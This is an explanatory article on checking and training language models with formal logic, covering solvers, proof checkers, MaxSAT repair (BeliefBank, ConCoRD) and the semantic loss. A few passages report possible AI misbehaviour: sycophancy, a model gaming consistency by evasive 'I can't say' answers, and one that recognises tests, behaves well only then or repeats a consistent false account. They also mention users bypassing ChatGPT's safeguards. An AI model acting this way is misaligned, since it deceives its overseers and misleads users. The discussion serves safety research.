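# Checking what language models say with formal logic: training, translation and reliability

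## What is logical consistency, and what can a formal checker test?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models write fluently, but their method of prediction doesn't guarantee that one sentence is consistent with the next. Formal logic has exact rules about which statements can all be true together, and computer scientists have been writing programs that apply those rules since the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers are now trying to use such programs to test, correct or help train language models.

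Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, asked Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" The model answered "true" to both. These answers contradict each other, so we can tell that one is wrong without knowing anything about albatrosses. A newer model has the same problem. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of their plainly worded questions correctly, but got the plain question and all four of its logical rewordings right in only 60.3% of cases.

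### Consistency, factuality and entailment

A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true together in some possible situation, however outlandish. Factuality means agreement with the actual world or, in practice, with a trusted record of it. Calanzone and colleagues measure factuality against a knowledge base, a stored list of statements labelled true or false, such as "an albatross is a bird" (true) and "a computer is a bird" (false). A model is factual on an item if its answer matches the stored label.

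The two properties come apart easily. Take these three sentences:

- Every albatross is a fish.
- Every fish lives in a tree.
- Every albatross lives in a tree.

All three sentences are false, but they are consistent, and the third follows from the first two. A logical test will find nothing wrong with them, because finding the mistake requires checking facts about albatrosses. Measures of how steady a model's answers are can miss errors in a similar way. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers to two presentations of the same problem and counts matching wrong answers as agreement, so shared errors can keep the agreement score high.

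Inconsistency is more informative than consistency. If a set of statements is inconsistent, at least one of them is false, so a contradiction reveals an error even when there is no trusted record to check against. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?", yes to "Does a bird have wings?" and no to "Does a magpie have wings?" Any two of these answers are consistent, but all three together are not, so a program that compared statements only in pairs would miss the contradiction. Logic alone also gives no reason to correct the last answer rather than one of the others. That takes knowledge of magpies, or at least some measure of how confident the model was in each answer.

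Premises entail a conclusion if it is true in every case in which they are all true. This is stricter than everyday inference. Cheng and colleagues give the premises "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge" and "Harry read *Walden*". Most readers would conclude that Harry gained knowledge. But neither premise establishes that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book, so a program given only these premises will answer "uncertain". This is correct because, if Harry were not a person, both premises could be true without his gaining knowledge.

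### Two formal languages

Before a program can test any of this, someone has to write the statements in a language with fixed rules. The simplest is propositional logic, which treats whole statements as units and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Let B stand for "an albatross is a bird" and A for "an albatross is an animal". Then

B → A

reads "if an albatross is a bird, then an albatross is an animal". The formula is false in exactly one case, the one where B is true and A is false. Calanzone and colleagues write their training rules in this language. Its weakness is that it cannot see inside a statement: the rule for albatrosses and the same rule for magpies are two unrelated formulas, and a third bird needs a third.

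First-order logic opens the statement up. It has objects, properties, relations, and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give this formula:

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

This single formula covers every student. It reads "for every x, if x is a student, then there exists a y such that y is an exam and x passed y", or in ordinary English, "every student passed some exam". The English sentence could also mean that there was one exam they all passed, so a translator has to choose between the two meanings.

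### How a solver decides entailment

A solver is a program that automatically searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together, or shows that there is none. This tests consistency, but it can also test entailment. To check whether some premises entail a conclusion, a user gives the solver the premises and the *negation* of the conclusion. If that set is inconsistent, there is no case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, which means that the premises entail the conclusion. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page of the guide to the widely used solver Z3, states the same principle for single formulas: a formula is always true precisely when nothing can make its negation true.

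Cheng and colleagues have an example about nails and electricity that shows the procedure well. Cut down to a single nail, n, it runs like this:

1. ∀x (Iron(x) → Metal(x)): whatever is iron is metal. (Premise)
2. ∀x (Metal(x) → Conducts(x)): whatever is metal conducts electricity. (Premise)
3. Iron(n): the nail is iron. (Premise)
4. ¬Conducts(n): the nail does not conduct electricity. (Negated conclusion)
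5. Metal(n), from lines 1 and 3.
6. Conducts(n), from lines 2 and 5.
7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

So the premises entail that the nail conducts. Testing both a claim and its negation against the premises gives three possible verdicts. If the premises contradict the negation, the claim is true given the premises. If they contradict the claim itself, it is false given the premises. If they contradict neither, the verdict is "unknown". In many logical reasoning test sets, language models must choose among these three answers. When there is no contradiction, a solver such as Z3 can often produce an assignment that makes all the formulas true, which is a counterexample to the supposed entailment.

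This procedure can mislead when the premises contradict each other. Suppose a solver is given the two albatross answers as premises, that it is an organism and that it is not, and is asked whether it follows that the moon is cheese. The solver adds "the moon is not cheese", looks for a contradiction, and finds the one already in the premises, so it correctly reports that the conclusion follows. Inconsistent premises entail everything, because they can't all be true, so there is no case in which they are true and the conclusion is false. Anyone who relies on the answer "it follows" should therefore test the premises for consistency first.

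### How a proof checker differs

A proof checker takes a formal proof and checks that each step obeys the rules. It does not search for the proof, which someone else has to supply. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, which mathematicians and software engineers use to write machine-checked proofs, are built around such a checker.

Checking a proof can take much less work than finding one, even on a toy problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) proves that something is an R from three premises: everything is a P or a Q, every P is an R, and every Q is an R. A naive search for a contradiction between the premises and the negated conclusion produces 21 lines and derives one formula six times. A better-directed search takes eight lines, four of which only state the premises and the negated conclusion, so a checker given this version has four inferences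 to check. The difference between finding and checking matters a great deal for research problems, which can need derivations of hundreds of thousands of steps.

Since the checker inspects the finished proof, nobody has to trust whatever produced it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* makes this point about tactics, the programs that help build proofs in Lean. Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated because Lean's kernel, the small core that does the checking, examines the proofs they produce. A language model can produce a proof instead of a tactic, and the kernel will check it in the same way.

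A solver that finds a counterexample shows that the conclusion does not follow, but a checker that rejects a proof shows only that this proof fails. The claim may still have a valid proof that nobody submitted. Accepting a proof also doesn't settle what the theorem's statement means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes that question from whether the theorem has a valid proof, and the kernel checks only the proof's validity.

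### Soundness, completeness and searches that never end

A method of proof is sound if everything it derives follows from the premises, and complete if it can derive everything that follows. Either property is trivial to get without the other, since a program that rejects every inference is sound and one that accepts every inference is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks soundness higher because an incomplete program only misses some conclusions, while an unsound one can derive falsehoods from true information. Soundness concerns the steps of an argument, not the truth of its premises, so a sound checker can accept the argument about tree-dwelling albatrosses, whose conclusion follows from false premises.

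In propositional logic, a solver can be sound, complete and certain to finish, because a program can try every combination of true and false for a finite set of basic statements. Twenty statements have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. Each further statement doubles the number, so trying them all can become impractical.

First-order logic offers no such assurance, because "for all" may range over a collection of any size, including an infinite one. Kurt Gödel proved that whenever a conclusion follows in first-order logic, it has a finite proof, so a program that generates every possible proof, shortest first, will eventually find it. If the conclusion does not follow, the program never stops. A better program can recognise some of these cases, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can recognise all of them. Entailment in first-order logic is therefore *semi-decidable*,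 which means that a search can always confirm in finite time that a conclusion follows, but may run forever when it does not.

Even simple premises can cause this problem. Suppose that everyone has an ancestor, that an ancestor of one's ancestor is also one's ancestor, and that nobody is their own ancestor. It doesn't follow that somebody is a giant. To show this, a solver can try to build a family that fits the premises and contains no giants. It starts with Ann, who needs an ancestor, Bob, who needs an ancestor, Carol, and so on. The line can never loop back, because that would make somebody their own ancestor, so only an infinite family fits. According to Microsoft's guide, Z3 will probably never return on formulas like this, which can be satisfied only by something infinite.

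The lecture slides *Logic and Resolution* state that resolution, a standard rule for deriving contradictions, eventually finds a contradiction in any inconsistent set of statements but may never stop on a consistent first-order set. In principle, then, a checker can always find a contradiction in a model's statements if one exists, but it may never confirm that there is none. In practice, people set a time limit. A solver that runs out of time also returns something like "unknown", which is different from finding that the premises leave a question open.

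A checker can be guaranteed to reach an answer if the formulas use only part of the language. Given enough time, Z3 always reaches an answer on formulas that have no quantifiers and use only its core built-in theories. It can also decide some restricted classes of formulas with quantifiers, including one whose formulas contain only named objects, properties and relations, and "for all". The nail problem is in this class, but the ancestor problem isn't, because "everyone has an ancestor" requires another ancestor for each new person added.

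### Where a verifier can be attached to a language model

A verifier is a formal tool, either a solver or a proof checker, that checks a model's output. Researchers have attached verifiers to language models at four points.

One option is to correct the answers after the model has given them. The model answers a batch of related questions, and a list of rules specifies how the answers bear on each other. A MaxSAT solver then flips the answers that fit worst. This kind of solver satisfies as many weighted constraints as it can when it cannot satisfy them all. In the magpie case, it might change the final "no" to "yes". The model itself does not change, and Calanzone and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only the answers within a single call to the solver, so the same fact can come out differently in the next call.

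Models can also be trained to follow logical rules. Calanzone and colleagues use a penalty called the *semantic loss*, which applies whenever the model gives probability to combinations of answers that break a rule, such as "an albatross is a bird" with "an albatross is not an animal". After training, the model runs without a solver, which avoids a delay, but a particular answer can still break the rule.

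A third arrangement applies the verifier at run time, to text as the model produces it. In the version Cheng and colleagues describe, a language model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver works out the answer, and a language model turns the result back into prose. If the translation is right, the reasoning is as dependable as the solver.

Finally, the verdict can serve as a reward. The model proposes proofs or formulas, the verifier checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses this method to translate written requirements into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. The system samples several translations of each requirement, scores them partly on the results from formal tools, and shifts the model towards those with higher scores. In formal mathematics, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026)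 describes, proofs that have passed the checker can also become training data for the next round. A verifier's verdicts are far less noisy than human ratings. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls such signals "unusually clean", but adds that they help only if the surrounding software exposes them in enough detail to give the model feedback on partial progress as well as on finished proofs.

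## Who has proposed joining language models to formal checkers, and why?

Many proposals to join language models to formal checkers mix three different aims. These are to stop a model from contradicting itself, to make its statements true, and to make its reasoning auditable, so that someone else can trace a conclusion back to the premises and rules behind it.

A model that made only true statements would also be consistent, but otherwise achieving one aim does not guarantee another. Consistent statements can be false, and a valid derivation can start from false premises, as the albatross examples showed. A model may also get every answer right without giving any reasons.

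### Translating mathematics in order to learn to reason

In mathematics the three aims nearly coincide, because a proof that passes the checker can be inspected and its conclusion is true if the axioms are. Christian Szegedy, then at Google Research, wanted to use this to build a general reasoner. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argued that a system could learn to reason in every area of mathematics and computer science by learning autoformalization, the automatic translation of natural language into a formal language.

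In a 2019 draft of the paper, Szegedy explains why he didn't propose training on formal mathematics alone. Very little mathematics has been formalized, because translating it by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took over 20 person-years. A system trained only on formal mathematics would have few problems to practise on, and if it invented its own definitions, people would struggle to understand its results. Someone would also have to formalize each new subject before the system could work on it.

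Szegedy's basic design has two parts, a translator and a prover. The translator turns an informal statement into several candidate formal versions. The prover tries to prove or refute each one until it finds a version that is correct but not trivial. That version can then help train the translator. Szegedy expected the two parts to improve each other, because a better prover can fill larger gaps in an informal argument and a better translator gives the prover more material.

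The weakness of this loop is that proving a formal statement doesn't show that it means the same as the original. For example, the translator might turn "there are infinitely many primes" into "there are infinitely many numbers". The prover would succeed, and the mistranslation would enter the training data. Szegedy listed this as one of four ways the project could fail. If the filter were too weak, the system would learn from its own mistakes and translate worse and worse. The other three were that the first translator might be too poor to get the loop started, that the system might clog up with incorrect statements it could never verify, and that its skill might not carry over from one branch of mathematics to another.

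Szegedy expected the loop, if it worked, to produce a system that could check mathematical papers and write programs with proofs that they are correct. He thought this system could eventually supply the reasoning for other AI systems. Translation has improved considerably since then. Wu, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) that language models translated 25.3% of a set of mathematical competition problems perfectly. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) describe "amazing progress" during 2025, but add that people had still checked or corrected the translations.

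Szegedy's larger claim was that skill at translating mathematics would lead to general reasoning. He argued that anything we can specify precisely counts as mathematics. Better translation of mathematics does not establish this larger claim. Most of what people ask chatbots about doesn't come with a precise specification, so someone would have to write one.

### Checking answers against a store of axioms

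Douglas Lenat's company Cycorp spent four decades writing down everyday knowledge in this way. Its system, Cyc, contains tens of millions of hand-written rules and other assertions, such as that animals have heads and that a horse keeps the same head for life. The work took about 2,000 person-years. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, proposed pairing Cyc with language models, which they criticised for producing text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. They suggested five ways to do this:

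- Cyc and the language model could challenge each other's claims, for example by each having to explain the negation of what the other said. This would help to catch invented facts.
- Cyc could remove false statements from training text. It could also generate millions or billions of commonsense statements for training, including ones that people rarely bother to write, such as that people believe cats can breathe.
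- The language model could translate English into CycL, Cyc's formal language. Cyc would repair the translation and test whether it could already prove or disprove the result.
- Cyc could draw new conclusions from what a user and a chatbot had said so far, and pass them to the chatbot.
- Cyc could supply the reasoning behind a claim, with a source for every fact and rule.

The Cyc team tried the translation step by asking GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to translate a question into CycL. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a date in September 2022. The result looked impressive at first, but it represented the date as doing the touching and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus thought it might still be easier for Cyc to start from a garbled formula plus the English sentence than from the English alone.

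Their best example of auditing comes from a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic, in which Cyc worked with statistical correlations instead of a language model. Given a correlation between a genetic mutation and a disease, Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain it. Such a chain often implied something else that the researchers could check in patient records, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels.

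Cyc's reasoning is harder to rely on than to audit because most of its rules are true only by default. From rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile", Cyc can conclude that a parent watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Lenat and Marcus call this an argument rather than a proof because each rule has exceptions. If a conclusion depends on ten independent rules and each holds 95% of the time, all ten hold at once about 60% of the time.

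Speed was also a problem. The team switched off Cyc's general theorem prover after finding that more than a million queries in a row had timed out there. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. Outsiders have also had little chance to build on the system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and says that its reception outside Cycorp has been lukewarm.

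A smaller store of knowledge may be enough for a single subject. An ontology is a formal vocabulary, with an intended meaning for each symbol and background axioms that relate them. Monti, Kutz and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies*, proposed a loop that uses one to correct a model without retraining it:

1. A prompt asks the model for a short answer, using simple concepts that appear in the ontology.
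2. A translation program turns the answer into a formula.
3. A solver tests whether the formula is consistent with the ontology.
4. If it isn't, the solver extracts a minimal set of formulas that already contradict each other. Another program puts the conflict into English and sends it to the model as an objection, and the model tries again.

Suppose the ontology contains "Percy is an albatross", "every albatross is a bird" and "no bird is a fish". If the model answers that Percy is a fish, the solver finds a contradiction, and the next prompt can include it. If the model answers that Percy is forty years old, the answer passes whether or not it is true, because the ontology contains nothing about his age. The loop can catch a false answer only if it contradicts the ontology.

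Monti and colleagues motivate the loop with an argument from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token has a probability p of making the answer incorrect, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, a 500-token answer would be correct about 61% of the time. This calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and the loop is meant to give it a chance to recover.

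This works only if the model understands the objection. Monti and colleagues acknowledged that the language models of the time were weak at logic, especially negation. They presented the loop as a preliminary roadmap and did not test whether models would correct themselves.

### Proving that a system is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to verify what an AI system does, not only what it says. They argue that testing can't give enough assurance for the most dangerous systems, because testers may miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

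Their alternative has three components. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain security holes. The world model describes the inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do.

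This proposal doesn't require a language model to write logic or to avoid contradictions in its text. Dalrymple and colleagues mention truthfulness as a property people might want to specify, but explain why such properties are hard to formalize for a chatbot. A rule against harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice. A rule against advice the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

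Any guarantee is also limited by the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε. If a proof shows that the system meets the specification over n steps in the model, the probability that it does so in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

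Some may object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, whether or not anyone writes them down. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Even so, people might not be able to build a model they can inspect and use in a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

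Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that gives probabilities instead of formal proofs. One part generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions by estimating how likely an answer is to be true. They intend the system to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It could act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

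Probabilities have to satisfy their own consistency rules. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and if A entails B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Bengio and colleagues describe a training objective whose single optimal solution gives the correct conditional probabilities and so would obey these rules. Real training only approximates that solution, although they expect more computing power to bring it closer. A system can also obey the rules and still be inaccurate, for example by giving "an albatross is a fish" a probability of 90% and its negation 10%.

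### Scoring answers together

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, focus on how a model's answers relate to each other. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss some faults. A sycophantic model, for example, changes its answers to suit the opinions of the person asking. Each answer may look reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares the conversations.

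They therefore propose an objective that scores a set of answers together. Let x₁, …, xₙ be related questions and y₁, …, yₙ the model's answers. A consistency function φ gives the whole set a score, which is higher when the answers fit together better. In one version of the proposal, training tries to maximise

𝓛(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

θ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters, and 𝓛(θ) is the model's score on ordinary training. E is the average over the answers the model might give, and λ is the weight given to consistency.

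For many purposes, φ can express the rule "if the inputs are related by R, the outputs must be related by S". Then φ is 0 if R → S is true and −1 if it is false, so the model loses a point only when R holds and S doesn't. To penalise sycophancy, R would hold when two prompts contain the same question but reveal different opinions, and S would hold when the two answers mean the same thing.

Developers could also treat consistency as a hard constraint by discarding inconsistent answers as the model produces them. Or they could have the model generate answers, select a consistent set and train the model on it. Pres and colleagues see several existing methods, including deductive closure training, as special cases of their scheme. The semantic loss is a similar kind of penalty.

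Their account of factual consistency covers what should happen when a model learns something new. For example, if training teaches the model to label "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" as true, it should then label "the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period" as false. In their rule, R holds when two statements contradict each other, and S holds when the two answers contradict each other.

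The "new fact" in this example is false, since four emperors have followed Meiji. A model that satisfied the rule would become more consistent by changing its other answers to fit the error.

The rule is also too strict. "An albatross is a fish" and "an albatross is a mammal" contradict each other, but both are false. A model that correctly answers "false" to both loses a point because the rule requires opposite answers. A better rule would forbid the model to call both statements true, and would require opposite answers only when one statement negates the other.

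Pres and colleagues suggest that people or another language model could judge consistency, and that programs could do so in some areas, such as reasoning and factual consistency, so their proposal does not require a formal checker.

They also apply the scheme to what a model says about itself. If a model says that it gets about 70% of mathematics questions right, its results should match, although checking this requires an answer key. If, according to its written reasoning, the answer depends on one detail of the question, changing that detail should change the answer as the reasoning implies. Auditors need this kind of test because written reasoning is of little use to them if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

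### Objections to training for consistency

Pres and colleagues consider the objection that their method only moves the difficulty, because developers must now specify the correct relations between answers instead of every correct answer. Pres and colleagues reply that recognising an inconsistency is much easier than writing consistent answers from scratch, and that current language models can do much of the judging. This is plausible for paraphrases, but the albatross example shows how easily a short logical rule can go wrong. A language model acting as judge may also share the blind spots of the model it is judging.

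A model can also satisfy a consistency rule by evasively answering "I can't say" to everything, since it will then never contradict itself. Pres and colleagues would therefore combine consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers. Alternatively, developers could apply consistency training at the end, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Both approaches discourage evasion, but it could still be the best strategy if consistency gets too much weight.

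Other abilities may suffer too, because some tasks call for flexibility and sensitivity to context. Pres and colleagues say it is an open empirical question when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid. They argue that a model able to explain its own behaviour reliably would be useful in high-stakes work even if it were somewhat less accurate.

Another reason for doubt is that larger general-purpose models have often outperformed models into which researchers built symmetries and other structure by hand. Pres and colleagues respond that they would constrain a model's behaviour but not its architecture. They accept that ordinary training might produce consistency given enough data, but they think developers have nearly exhausted the data they can easily obtain.

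Pres and colleagues discuss risks to safety in an appendix. If people judge consistency from a model's explanations, they may reward explanations that are persuasive but wrong. Strong pressure to be consistent might also lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, because this could be a more efficient way to make its behaviour match its self-descriptions. Such a model might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. The paper also cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models set up to study it.

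Pres and colleagues don't think these risks are decisive. They expect a model that describes its own behaviour reliably to be easier to oversee, and suggest that it might report an intention to deceive. They also argue that deception becomes harder to keep up as the tests cover more situations. This argument is most convincing if training has already made the model's explanations faithful. A deceptive model could instead learn to give the same false account every time. Pres and colleagues accept that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty.

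## How can a model's answers be made to obey logical rules?

Developers can either repair a model's answers with a solver or train the model to follow the rules itself.

### Repairing answers after the fact

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) uses repair partly because earlier attempts to train models for consistency had raised accuracy only slightly or not at all. It places Macaw, the question-answering model from the magpie example, inside a larger system that stores its yes/no answers. Each answer is weighted by the model's confidence in it, and rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" have weights too. A MaxSAT solver then looks for the true/false labels that minimize the total weight of the answers and rules they violate.

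Suppose Macaw answers, with confidence 0.9, that a poodle is a dog and, with confidence 0.6, that a poodle has no tail. The rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, which adds a penalty of 0.8. The penalty is 0.9 for changing the answer about dogs and 0.6 for changing the answer about tails. The solver chooses the smallest penalty, so it changes the second answer to say that a poodle has a tail. If the confidence in that answer had been 0.85, the solver would have kept both answers and broken the rule.

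Kassner and colleagues tested the system on about 12,500 simple statements about 85 animals and plants. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a model accepts most of the true statements and few of the false ones. Repair raised F1 from 69.3 to 85.8 out of 100. They measured consistency by counting how often the system accepted the "then" part of a rule when it accepted the "if" part. This rate rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. They also tried reminding Macaw of three related answers before each new question. Reminders alone raised F1 to 79.5, and reminders and repair together raised it to 86.6.

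Macaw's mistakes suited this method because most of them were false statements that it accepted. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. One of the false ones was that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules about mutually exclusive categories can catch many of these errors. For example, Macaw accepted that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

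The same weighing of evidence can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. The solver concluded that a rat is a cat because several weak rules connecting these properties with cats together outweighed a strong rule against that conclusion.

The test also favoured the solver, because Kassner and colleagues labelled some statements by hand and derived the other labels from the rules. A system that got the hand-labelled statements right and followed the rules would match the other labels too. The gain in accuracy might be smaller on facts that someone had checked independently.

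### Guessing how the answers are related

BeliefBank needs someone to collect the rules first. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaces those rules with the predictions of a natural language inference model, a second language model that classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper's system, ConCoRD, collects several candidate answers to each question, uses that model to predict how they are related, and then chooses one answer per question with a MaxSAT solver.

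In the ConCoRD example, the first model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose that for Afghanistan it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.55 and Kabul 0.45, and for Georgia it gives Tbilisi 0.9. ConCoRD scores each answer by its odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplies the scores. If two chosen answers contradict each other, it also multiplies by the probability that the second model is wrong about the contradiction, say 0.1. Choosing Tbilisi twice scores 1.22 × 9 × 0.1, or about 1.1. Choosing Kabul for Afghanistan and Tbilisi for Georgia scores 0.82 × 9, or about 7.4, so ConCoRD changes the first answer to Kabul. In practice, a tuned setting controls the relative weight of the two models.

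On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of Macaw-Large from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. When Mitchell and colleagues used the collected rules instead of the guessed relations, consistency was slightly higher, at 93.4%, but F1 was only 86.2. They suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the doubtful ones worked better than strictly applying a fixed list of rules.

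The gains were smaller on harder questions. For groups of related questions about a picture, ConCoRD raised one model's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and another's from 78.4% to 80.4%. Mitchell and colleagues also tested it on Natural Questions, a set of more varied factual questions, giving the system a relevant sentence from a document for each one. The largest model's F1 rose from 33.2 to 35.1. Always choosing the best of its four candidate answers would have given 42.3, so the system often failed to pick a better available answer.

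REFLEX, which Kassner and others introduced in 2023, builds a graph of a model's beliefs and the relations between them, then applies a MaxSAT solver. According to Calanzone and colleagues, the beliefs come from a model already trained on implications. The graph makes the structure behind an answer explicit, but REFLEX still needs a solver at run time, as BeliefBank and ConCoRD do.

### Turning a rule into a training penalty

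Calanzone and colleagues moved the logic into training. They call the resulting models LoCo-LMs, short for logically consistent language models. Their penalty, the semantic loss, can be calculated by hand for a simple rule:

"A daffodil is a flower" → "a daffodil is mortal"

The first step is to ask the model whether each statement is true and read off the probability it gives to answering "true". Suppose this probability is p₁ = 0.9 for "flower" and p₂ = 0.6 for "mortal". The next step is to calculate the probability of each combination of answers.

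| Flower | Mortal | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | obeyed |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | broken |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | obeyed |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | obeyed |

The combinations that obey the rule have a total probability of P = 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.64. The semantic loss is the negative natural logarithm of this total:

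L = −ln(0.64) = 0.446

The loss is zero if the rule is certain to hold, and it grows without limit as the probability that the rule holds approaches zero.

Training changes the model in whatever direction reduces the loss. To find that direction, we need the gradients, which give the rate at which the loss changes as each probability increases. Since only one combination breaks the rule, P = 1 − p₁(1 − p₂), and the gradients are:

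∂L/∂p₁ = (1 − p₂)/P = 0.4/0.64 = 0.625

∂L/∂p₂ = −p₁/P = −0.9/0.64 = −1.406

The negative gradient means that raising p₂ reduces the loss, so training pushes the model towards "a daffodil is mortal". The positive gradient means that lowering p₁ also reduces the loss, so training pushes the model away from "a daffodil is a flower", but less than half as strongly.

This second push can make the model's answers worse. If p₁ falls to 0.1 while p₂ stays at 0.6, the rule holds with probability 0.96 and the loss drops to 0.041. Keeping p₁ at 0.9 and raising p₂ to about 0.956 would give the same loss, so the rule alone does not favor the model that still answers correctly about what a daffodil is.

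Calanzone and colleagues deal with this by adding the stored label for the premise. If the knowledge base lists "a daffodil is a flower" as true, only the case where both statements are true counts. The loss at the original probabilities is then −ln(0.54) = 0.616, and both gradients are negative, so training raises both probabilities. Denying the premise would now raise the loss to 2.81. The rule also lets the model learn from an unlabelled fact, because whenever "flower" is true, the loss falls as the probability of "mortal" rises.

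### Adding up the combinations

Listing every combination, as in the daffodil table, soon becomes impractical as rules get longer. Calculating the total probability of the combinations that satisfy a formula is called weighted model counting. It is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method is fast in every case.

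Many useful rules have a structure that makes the sum much easier. Calanzone and colleagues use a compiler to turn each rule into a circuit, which is a network of additions and multiplications. Take the rules "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal" and "if an albatross breathes, it is an animal". Let b, r and a be the probabilities that the model gives to "bird", "breathes" and "animal". Five of the eight combinations obey both rules, but instead of adding five products, a circuit can compute

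a + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − r)

The first term covers every case in which the albatross is an animal, and the second covers the case in which all three statements are false. These cases never overlap, so the circuit counts nothing twice. Running a circuit takes time proportional to its size. A complicated rule can still produce an enormous circuit, but BeliefBank's rules are short, and compiling one and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

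The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, so it can multiply 0.9 by 0.6. Calanzone and colleagues argue that this assumption suits many language models, because the probabilities of the facts are independent once the model's internal state is fixed. They acknowledge a criticism by van Krieken and others that the assumption can bias what a model learns.

For example, suppose a model has no evidence about whether a certain bird migrates, and gives a probability of 0.5 to each of the statements "it migrates" and "it does not migrate". These probabilities correctly add up to 1. But if the answers are independent, exactly one statement is marked true only half the time, so the loss is −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.693. The loss reaches zero only when the model gives one statement a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. It therefore pushes the model to become certain of one statement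 even when it has no evidence for either.

### What the semantic loss achieved

Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on facts about seven things, including albatrosses, computers and daffodils, then tested it on the 85 animals and plants in BeliefBank. For the main comparison, they trained it without the facts that appear only in the "then" part of a rule, so the model had to work those out. In the table, "premises" means the remaining facts. All scores are out of 100.

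| Training | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 |
| None, but with ConCoRD's repair | 91 | 91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on premises | 3 | 72 |
| Semantic loss on premises | 96 | 99 |
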